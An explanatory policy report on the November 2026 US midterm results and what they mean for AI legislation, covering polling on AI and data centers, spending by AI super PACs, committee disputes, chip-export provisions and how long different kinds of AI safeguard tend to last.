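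## The November 2026 elections and the incoming Congress

### The result

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. A month later they had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Many reports give the House result as 259–173, which was correct until a recount in southern Minnesota ended on 3 December. The Democrat, Jake Johnson, won by 317 votes, as Commander (2026) reports in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December. Republicans are favoured in both, so the final count will probably be 260–175.

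From January, Democrats will chair the committees, issue the subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. They will still need some Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

Democrats won mainly for reasons other than AI. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) cites the AP Voter Poll of about 79,500 people, in which 44% said they had cast their House vote to oppose Trump, about two-thirds said his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly a third called the war with Iran a crucial factor.

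### What voters said about AI

The most quoted figure on AI is 56%, which Crowell & Moring describe as the share of voters who called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figure comes from an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits it into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major", but describes the question as being about data centers alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. If that was the poll's wording, the "and" in Crowell & Moring's version makes a question about data centers look like one about AI in general. None of these accounts mentions extinction or loss of control.

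Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican pollster, got a very different result. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that when his firm asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%. The two results are compatible, because a voter who rates each issue separately can call five of them "major", while a voter who has to pick the most important will usually pick prices or Trump. So AI probably decided few votes by itself, though many voters had it in mind. Buchanan also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

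Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 76% of respondents in the NBC poll said they would oppose a new one in their community. Republican candidates who turned against data centers late gained little from it. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then announced a halt to new data center permits in 2026. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only" and beat him.

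The reasons people give for opposing data centers are mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by a group of survey researchers, describes an August poll of 1,000 adults. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. One of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a massive scale, which is close to the safety bills' purpose, but this was a minority concern.

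The researchers also found that people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't prove that data centers changed anyone's vote, since someone who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centers because he praised them.

There is better evidence of general unease about AI. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", AP reported. This is the most useful figure for judging support for a slowdown, but people can think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan,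 said voters felt "like the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

AP did not break down the 64% by party. The closest substitute is the August survey, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. CBS News also found a majority of Republicans opposed. The parties seem to be moving apart on AI's environmental impact. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the rise.

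A member of Congress could fairly read all this as strong support for limits on data centers, moderate support for some oversight of AI companies, and little guidance about superintelligence. The Senate's first move after the election, a 73 to 25 vote on 9 November to take up a bipartisan energy bill, fits that reading because the bill would, among other things, protect households from electricity costs caused by data centers.

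Still, some Democrats campaigned on the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, attacked "tech titans" in his victory speech for building bunkers while warning that their own product could cause it.

### The money

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation. Most of their money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

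| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei and other safety advocates; Anthropic, through a related nonprofit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
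| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with one race unclear | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and most of the results come from NDTV Profit, which listed two of Leading the Future's races as undecided. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi has since lost one of them (CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*).

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but it counts only House and Senate races. The higher total probably includes state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds.

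*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. The condition on Anthropic's gift doesn't fully separate the company from the campaigning, because a gift for other purposes can free up money for campaigns.

Leading the Future's win rate is misleading because the group mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The riskier candidates that Leading the Future backed usually lost. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state Trump had carried by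 18 points. Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, lost after the group spent more than $500,000 on each.

The wave against Republicans explains both these losses and the defeats of most Republicans backed by the pro-regulation side in close races. The losses therefore don't prove that voters punished the industry's candidates for their views on AI.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the industry meant his defeat to frighten other legislators. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

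The group also lost some of its donors because of the race. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller pro-regulation group, had a better result for its money. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group spent at least $1 million opposing Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and the Republican in Montana, both of whom lost. Two races are too few to show whether the group's result came from skill or luck.

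Elon Musk outspent the AI committees, putting more than $445 million into the elections. About $224 million of that went to help Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Leading the Future may get less access and fewer votes than it hoped from the candidates it backed. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after taking its help. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among those it helped most, wants "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members will now fear voters more than the industry's spending. He may be right about members in competitive seats. But the industry has an easier task than its opponents because it only has to stop bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that no AI regulation can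 pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

### Preparing for January

In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran, who wrote the kill-switch bill with Ted Lieu. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members had joined by the start of December. The caucus plans to help write bills and to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

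A caucus is an informal group that can't send a bill to the floor. It also has no subpoena power, so it will depend on companies' willingness to talk. Its main use may be to give Republicans like Moran a place to work on safety without joining a Democratic campaign against Trump.

The new committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that Democrats would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". They have promised to investigate Nvidia, the administration's export decisions, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The inquiry into incidents could matter most for safety. Without new legislation, a committee could subpoena OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack, or any audit a company has commissioned under the White House accord. Getting records from the White House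 would be harder, because it can fight a subpoena in court for months or years.

AI will compete for time with Democrats' other promises. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* describes a 100-day agenda on the cost of living, with early votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance subsidies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, said voters would be angry if Congress did nothing about affordability, health care and immigration, a list that did not include AI.

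Democrats are also arguing about which committee should handle AI. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee, a panel set up for one subject. Some incoming House chairs then lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to coordinate the work. Chris Van Hollen replied on 22 November with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The existing committees would keep working on bills that were nearly ready, while the joint committee developed proposals that spanned several committees' subjects.

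This procedural dispute over a new committee could decide whether any AI legislation passes. Overlapping claims by several committees probably helped to stall AI bills in 2024. But select and joint committees usually can't send bills to the floor themselves, and a new one needs members, staff and time to learn the subject. The chairs who object have a selfish motive, but they also have a reasonable point, since some of them already have bills under way.

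Van Hollen also wants the full Senate to take up bills faster when they leave committee with broad support from both parties. This seems more useful than either panel. Whether he gets any of this depends a lot on Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of a joint committee.

That same week, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency". He was asking Congress to act, not asking the president to declare a national emergency, which would give the president extra powers. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but argued that Congress should act to prevent a catastrophe anyway. He plans to reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Every bill that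 hasn't become law expires when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act, the kill switch and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program would also have to be reintroduced.

### Where Democrats disagree

Democrats who want binding rules for AI companies have not agreed on what should happen to state laws. On 19 November, Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would override less state law than the earlier version. But two other Democrats were among the earlier version's original sponsors. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, stressed the need to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness" in federal law.

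The election probably strengthened the states' side. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's, both won House seats with help from Public First. They would probably be reluctant to override their own work. Democrats also gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, so there may soon be more state AI laws to protect.

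But preemption is also the main thing Democrats can offer Republicans in exchange for votes. Jay Obernolte, for one, had not signed on to Trahan's changes. A bill that set only a federal minimum might unite Democrats but fail without Republican votes. Republicans might support a federal standard that states could not exceed, but it could lose the Democrats who care most about safety. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to look for common ground with the White House's March framework, though it might be hard to do this and still satisfy their own voters. The framework covers children and electricity prices at length, and a deal on those is plausible, but it would also have Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which is the point in dispute.

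They are more deeply divided over whether to pause AI development. Sanders and Greg Casar want a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence, a new House member from Michigan, campaigned against local data centers and also called for a pause. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Trahan, Maria Cantwell and Mark Warner would let companies keep building AI while they test and report. Van Hollen falls between the two groups because in September he asked Trump to consider a pause that China would join.

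Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, began spending a seven-figure sum in early December to argue for halting all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. But a pause would itself require a law, and a far more contested one than an incident-reporting rule, so Congress would have to pass the hardest law first to gain time for the easier ones. Aroneanu could answer that a pause is at least simple to write, and that the nuclear freeze movement shifted opinion without ever getting its freeze, though this supports the campaign more than the policy.

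For most Democrats, the practical choice is timing. They could pass reporting and testing rules in 2027 and keep arguing about the rest, but the bigger disputes could also hold up either of these. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", because the public is paying attention and state laws are putting pressure on Washington.

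### The defence bill as a test

Members of the outgoing Congress want to use the 2027 defence bill to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, a year after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 there. The bill gives the two parties a chance to show whether they will act together on AI against the president's preferences.

The best-known proposal is the AI OVERWATCH Act. As introduced, it would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. That power would be limited, because the president could veto the resolution to protect a licence his own department wanted to grant. A revised version would put the most advanced chips permanently off limits to China, for both purchase and remote use, so Congress would not have to act each time. Whether this would reverse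 Trump's decision on the H200 depends on which chips the final text covers.

Lawmakers were also trying to add parts of three other bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would track chips' locations to make them harder to smuggle.

The Nvidia scandal helped the effort. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and JD Vance lobbied its directors.

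Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that embarrassed the administration. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

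Chip restrictions had support in Congress long before the scandal. Mast's committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. The main change in November was in the behaviour of the leaders, who decide what gets into a final bill. Schumer cited Huang's return as a reason to act, and Jeffries and Mike Johnson both said they supported adding chip restrictions. Johnson's support is the most significant because he has sided with Trump on nearly everything else about AI.

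On 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment contained a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips, but the House-passed defence bill had nothing comparable. The restrictions were still proposals at the start of December. Negotiators had left a chip-export measure out of the previous year's defence bill, so support from both parties does not guarantee that the final bill will include the restrictions.

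Chips are about the easiest AI issue on which Congress can defy Trump. The proposed chip restrictions are in the defence bill, which is hard to vote against or veto because it includes a pay rise for the armed forces. Members who fear China and members who fear AI can both support them. Trump's administration had also just tightened its own rules on remote access to chips, so the two sides are closer than they were. Chip sellers would lose some foreign business under the restrictions, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to test models or report accidents.

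Passing the chip restrictions would be weak evidence that Congress could pass a safety bill, since Republicans who vote to keep chips from China often do so to help American AI companies go faster. But if Congress can't pass restrictions that the leaders of both parties in the House support, weeks after a spying scandal, it will probably struggle to pass compulsory testing over the president's objections.

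## How long each kind of safeguard can last

Any safety rule that Washington adopts in 2027 will have to survive a change of president in January 2029. When Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. The provision on nuclear launches that Congress had passed a month earlier stayed in force because he could not repeal it without Congress.

This table runs roughly from the easiest measures to undo to the hardest.

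| Measure | What it takes to undo it | A case from this dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A decision by the company | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough |
| White House accord | A signatory stops complying, with no set penalty | No signatory has announced that it is leaving, but the accord has no deadlines to miss |
| International agreement | Usually a decision by either government | Bessent announced an understanding on military AI that neither government has published |
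| Executive order | A later president's signature | Trump revoked Biden's order |
| Agency's condition on federal money | New terms for the next grants, or a court ruling | Trump kept Biden's DNA-screening condition and proposed to enforce it |
| Agency rule | Usually a new round of public comment and reasons that satisfy a court | Biden's officials left office before they had finished their reporting rule |
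| State law | A vote in that state, an act of Congress or a court ruling | Colorado replaced its AI act before companies had to obey it |
| Defence-bill provision | Another act of Congress, often the next defence bill, unless it expires first | The nuclear provision outlasted Biden |
| Other federal statute | Another act of Congress, unless it expires first | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program would end after seven years |

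International agreements come near the top of the table because they are much easier to leave than to make. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew the United States from a 1972 treaty on missile defences without a vote in the Senate, which had approved joining it.

Agency rules vary widely in how long they last. Export controls are mostly exempt from the requirement for public comment, so Trump could quickly suspend the rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber if the president agrees. A rule finished in the last months of a presidency is therefore at risk if the other party then takes control of both the White House and Congress.

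A president cannot repeal a state law, so California's frontier AI law is safer from the White House than anything federal agencies have written. Either California's legislature or Congress could still end it.

Officials can also leave a rule in place but not enforce it, as Trump did with the law on TikTok. A duty that only one federal agency can enforce is vulnerable to this, no matter how hard it is to repeal.

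### What new presidents do with old orders

Presidents can generally amend, repeal or replace any earlier executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains. They cancel fewer orders than the history of AI policy might suggest. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change one another's orders, half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013 were later altered. Presidents amended 21%, revoked 31% and superseded 9%, with some orders falling into more than one group.

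In his first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's actions.

The 31% figure probably makes an AI order look safer than it is, because the total includes many routine orders that a successor would have little reason to revoke. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) explains an order's lifespan partly by the order's own characteristics. Biden's AI order was long and prominent, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

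Political conditions also affect whether an order lasts. *Between Two Fires*, which used data from 1955 to 2013, found that presidents were less likely to alter orders when they faced an opposing or united Congress, or when the public strongly disapproved of them. These pressures most affected large changes, such as revocations. In January 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers, so he had little to fear from Congress. A president who wanted to cancel a testing scheme in 2029 might have to consider whether angry committee chairs would hold hearings or block nominees.

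The study also helps explain why the safety reporting disappeared along with the equity provisions. Rewriting an order takes time and agreement among agencies, whereas revoking it takes only a yes-or-no decision. Fewer than 1% of the amendments made between 1949 and 2013 amounted to a rewrite. A president who wants a safety duty to survive should therefore put it in a short order of its own, so that a successor can revoke the rest of the policy and keep that order.

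Cancelling an order doesn't undo everything it led to. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after Trump revoked Biden's order. Some results of having no rule are harder to reverse. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights while no rule forbids it, a later president who restores the rule can't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

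### Agencies without a statute

CAISI, the government's testing center, still has no statute behind it. The best figures on what this means for an agency's survival come from *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), which followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 had ended. The paper gives this as 62%, though 251 out of 426 is 59%. Either figure supports Lewis's rejection of the common belief that government agencies live forever.

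Lewis estimated how different conditions changed an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it would end in a given year if it had survived until then:

- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the hazard by about 67%.
- The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House.

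Suppose a statutory agency has a 2% chance of ending in a normal year, a figure invented for illustration. Under an unfriendly president, the chance rises to about 3.3% a year, or 13% over a four-year term. An agency without a statute would have about a 4% chance of ending in a normal year, and about a 24% chance over four years of an unfriendly president. In this example, a statute cuts the risk by about half but doesn't remove it.

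These estimates fit CAISI imperfectly. Lewis left out offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual. He counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, but not if only its name had. CAISI's name and some of its priorities have changed, but it stayed in the Commerce Department, so under his rules it would probably count as surviving.

A change of purpose may be a bigger danger to CAISI than closure. Lewis notes that when an agency ends, another usually takes over its functions. If a president closed CAISI, the National Security Agency could keep testing models for hacking ability, but perhaps nobody would test for loss of control. A statute that created CAISI without saying what it must test would do more to prevent its closure than to prevent the neglect of such tests.

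Lewis suggests that specific statutory wording, fixed procedures and budget arrangements may protect a policy better than the design of an agency. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has examples of both approaches. The text sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and state attorneys general could sue a company that missed it. But the act's licensed verifiers depend on a Commerce Department official who is willing to license them. A hostile administration could quietly leave that part of the law unused, while the reporting duty would be harder to ignore.

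### What helps a statute survive

Congress does repeal major laws, though usually under particular conditions. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a study by two political scientists, Ragusa and Birkhead, who searched newspapers and reference books for major repeals between 1877 and 2012. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate what led to laws being repealed sooner.

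Repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had come to power after a long time in the minority. The two conditions reinforced each other. In the model, a typical increase in unity (one standard deviation) would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal for the Republicans who took Congress in 1995, but it made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws and wartime laws were among the most likely to be repealed.

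Ragusa and Birkhead measured a party's time out of power by counting the chambers it had failed to control over ten years, out of a possible ten (two in each of five Congresses). The Republicans' count was nine in 1995 and would be six if they won both chambers in 2028. A safety law passed in 2027 would therefore face a real risk of repeal in 2029, but probably a smaller one than the laws Republicans attacked in 1995.

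Getting both parties to write a law may not make it last longer. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, united ones. This may be because a mixed coalition settles for a compromise that nobody much likes, while a united majority can write a law that protects what it wants. The paper also found that divided government and disagreement between the House and the Senate affected the chance that a later Congress would amend a law.

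The finding is discouraging for Lori Trahan and her allies because the next Congress will write its laws under divided government. But Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. If Congress later turned a modest reporting law into a testing law, the law would count as less durable in their data, even though its sponsors would welcome the change.

Congress also has little alternative to a mixed coalition. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee examined votes on all laws enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found recent coalitions nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. They also identified 254 priorities of majority parties over about 30 years. According to Maryland Today, only ten of these (about 4%) became clear successes without support from the minority party and its top leaders.

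The obstacles that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. A party that wanted to repeal a reporting duty would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, but it could cut a testing center's funding with a simple majority, through a budget bill that opponents can't filibuster. Duties that companies must carry out at their own expense are therefore harder to undo than programs that need money from Congress every year.

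### The votes in January 2027

If every member votes and all the Democrats stay together, these are the Republican votes a safety bill would need.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

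The last figure was 31 before the Minnesota recount gave Democrats their 260th seat. Absences would make it easier to override a veto but not to end a filibuster, because an override takes two-thirds of the senators who vote, while ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of all senators. If four Republicans stayed away, an override would need eight Republican votes instead of eleven.

Four Republican senators whose terms run until at least 2029 have backed some kind of binding rule for AI developers. Josh Hawley has proposed a testing bill, John Kennedy a kill switch, and John Thune a draft bill with Amy Klobuchar. Jerry Moran of Kansas joined Mitt Romney's 2024 plan for federal oversight of the largest models. The four could end a filibuster if the Democrats stayed united, but each has backed a different proposal. Each Democrat who defected over state laws would have to be replaced by another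 Republican.

Getting eleven is much harder, because seven more Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party. In the House, the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors besides Jay Obernolte, according to Crowell & Moring, and several are Democrats. Adding Nathaniel Moran, Celeste Maloy and Mike Lawler, who have each worked on another AI bill, still leaves the total far below 30. Sponsorship understates support, since many members vote for bills they didn't sponsor. But voting to override a veto is a greater political risk than co-sponsoring a bill that may never reach the floor.

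Trump also needs to win only one of the two override votes. He could lose ten Republican senators and still protect his veto. A bill is therefore far more likely to become law if he tolerates it than if he opposes it. He could let it become law without his signature to avoid endorsing rules he had resisted.

The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, which 52 of the 53 Republicans supported, is weak evidence that these numbers are too pessimistic. The senators were voting to keep laws that states had already passed, and the vote gave no company a new federal duty. A conservative who thinks Washington should stay out of the matter had good reason to vote against the moratorium, and would have the same reason to vote against federal testing.

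Many of those senators were also protecting laws on child safety, deepfakes or musicians' voices, which a frontier safety bill would barely affect. Some Republicans might support federal testing only if the bill overrode state laws, even though they voted against overriding them in 2025. Support for Kennedy's or Hawley's bill is a much better guide than the 2025 vote to how a senator would vote on safety duties.

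### Whether AI safety is becoming a partisan issue

These numbers would get worse if Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Surveys from before September 2026 mostly suggest that voters had not yet divided by party on the issue.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, and is the only one of these studies to ask officials the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. Republicans supported regulation, including on safety, less than Democrats did in both years. But the gap showed some sign of shrinking, and by the second survey most of the Republicans supported government regulation.

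Surveys of the public are broadly similar. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, with little difference between the parties. In the same poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. A few weeks after Trump's June order, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they would support a formal review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

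Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found a clearer partisan gap, with Republicans more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. Asked to choose between stricter rules and the lead over China, a majority of all voters in its April 2026 survey still preferred stricter rules. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said in Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

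The parties look much further apart when a question mentions their leaders. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The question measured loyalty at least as much as opinions about AI, but a president relies on that loyalty when he asks his party to oppose a bill.

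Trust may follow the president's party too. In a March 2025 survey, shortly after Trump took office, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, although the parties were about equally concerned about the technology (Pew Research Center, 2025). If this difference reverses whenever the presidency changes parties, about half the country will always distrust a safeguard run by political appointees.

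Some of the companies have also acquired a partisan image. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was only 1 point in 2026, despite its fights with the administration.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad early support for AI policy in both parties, even for fairly controversial regulation. Because AI was new, there were no settled interest groups and no obvious cues from party leaders. The study examines four things that can end such bipartisan support: rival definitions of the problem, disputes over policy tools, the groups that become involved, and the part of government that takes charge.

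All four now apply. Trump describes AI mainly as a race with China, while Bernie Sanders calls it a national emergency. The administration wants voluntary agreements, and most Democrats want binding rules. Two networks of super PACs have together spent over $100 million, and committees and agencies are competing for control. Most of these surveys came too early to show whether Trump's use of the word "hoax" changed Republican opinion. The evidence suggests that voters' views are still fairly similar but their leaders' views are diverging, which leaves limited time to pass a law with votes from both parties.

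### Ways to make a safeguard last

Cross-party sponsors are the most obvious protection, because a Republican who helped write a law has a reason to defend it when Republicans regain power. Winning such a sponsor usually requires a concession, and in this dispute the main one on offer is overriding state law. If Democrats won Obernolte's support by overriding the frontier AI laws in California and New York, they would give up existing rules for a federal law that a later Congress could weaken.

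Lawmakers could also put a safety measure in the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. But a few leaders negotiate the final text, and they can drop a measure without a public vote. They dropped both preemption and chip controls in 2025. If a measure does get in, its opponents can try to undo it in the next year's bill, which the same leaders may negotiate. A rule on military AI or weapons testing also fits in the defence bill more easily than one on companies' internal research.

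A national security argument attracts Republicans who would reject the same rule if its sponsors called it consumer protection or AI ethics. That support probably explains why testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons survived the change of president in 2025 but the reporting duty did not. Security agencies also tend to have steadier budgets than a small office in the Commerce Department. The drawbacks are secrecy, as with the classified details of Trump's June scheme, and a narrower focus that may leave out loss of control over AI.

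Support from companies may be the most reliable protection. Once a company has hired auditors and trained its staff to report incidents, it has less to gain from repeal and may prefer that its competitors keep paying for the same things. Its lobbyists could then help defend the law. But companies will support the rules that suit them best. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden much state law. David Sacks would also have a stronger case for calling such a law a cartel if the largest developers had written it.

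Supporters could combine some of these methods in a short law that required developers to report serious incidents, let both federal and state officials enforce it, and left stricter state laws in place. It would need little federal money, and supporters could cite the attack on Hugging Face to argue for it on security grounds without relying on the risk of human extinction. Such a law would be fairly durable, but it would not require developers to test models before release. More ambitious rules would probably need more concessions, more money and more trust in whoever runs the agency.

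### The case for rules that are easy to change

Many people in the industry, and some outside it, would say that durability is the wrong aim because AI changes so quickly that a rule written in 2027 could be useless or harmful by 2030. A law that takes 60 Senate votes to pass usually takes 60 to correct. Voluntary standards and executive orders let officials adjust within weeks, as they did in June, when they released Fable 5 after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

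The bills provide some evidence for this view. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold can rise but never fall, and a durable law with a mistake like that could give people false confidence for years. Colorado, by contrast, could quickly replace a law that its own governor disliked.

An expiry date, like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, forces Congress to look at the rules again. But it also favours people who want no rules, since they only have to prevent a vote for the rules to lapse. The law on sharing information about cyber threats, for example, was due to lapse in December 2026 unless Congress acted.

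A better compromise would be to make the duties permanent but let the details change. Congress could require developers to test dangerous models and report accidents, and let an agency decide which models are dangerous and which tests to use. The law would then keep up with the technology. But a president who opposed the law could set the threshold for a dangerous model so high that the law covered nothing. Congress could limit this by writing into the law a minimum that the agency could only add to, though the minimum would have to still make sense several years later.

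The argument for flexibility is also much stronger against detailed technical rules than against simple ones. Better algorithms may make a computing threshold obsolete, but they probably wouldn't remove the need for a company to tell the government when its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers.

Supporters of flexibility also have reason to be wary of a federal ban on state AI laws, because the same Senate rules and veto would make it hard to repeal. If Congress passed a ban in 2027 and the federal rules proved inadequate, 41 senators could block a repeal and keep the states from responding.
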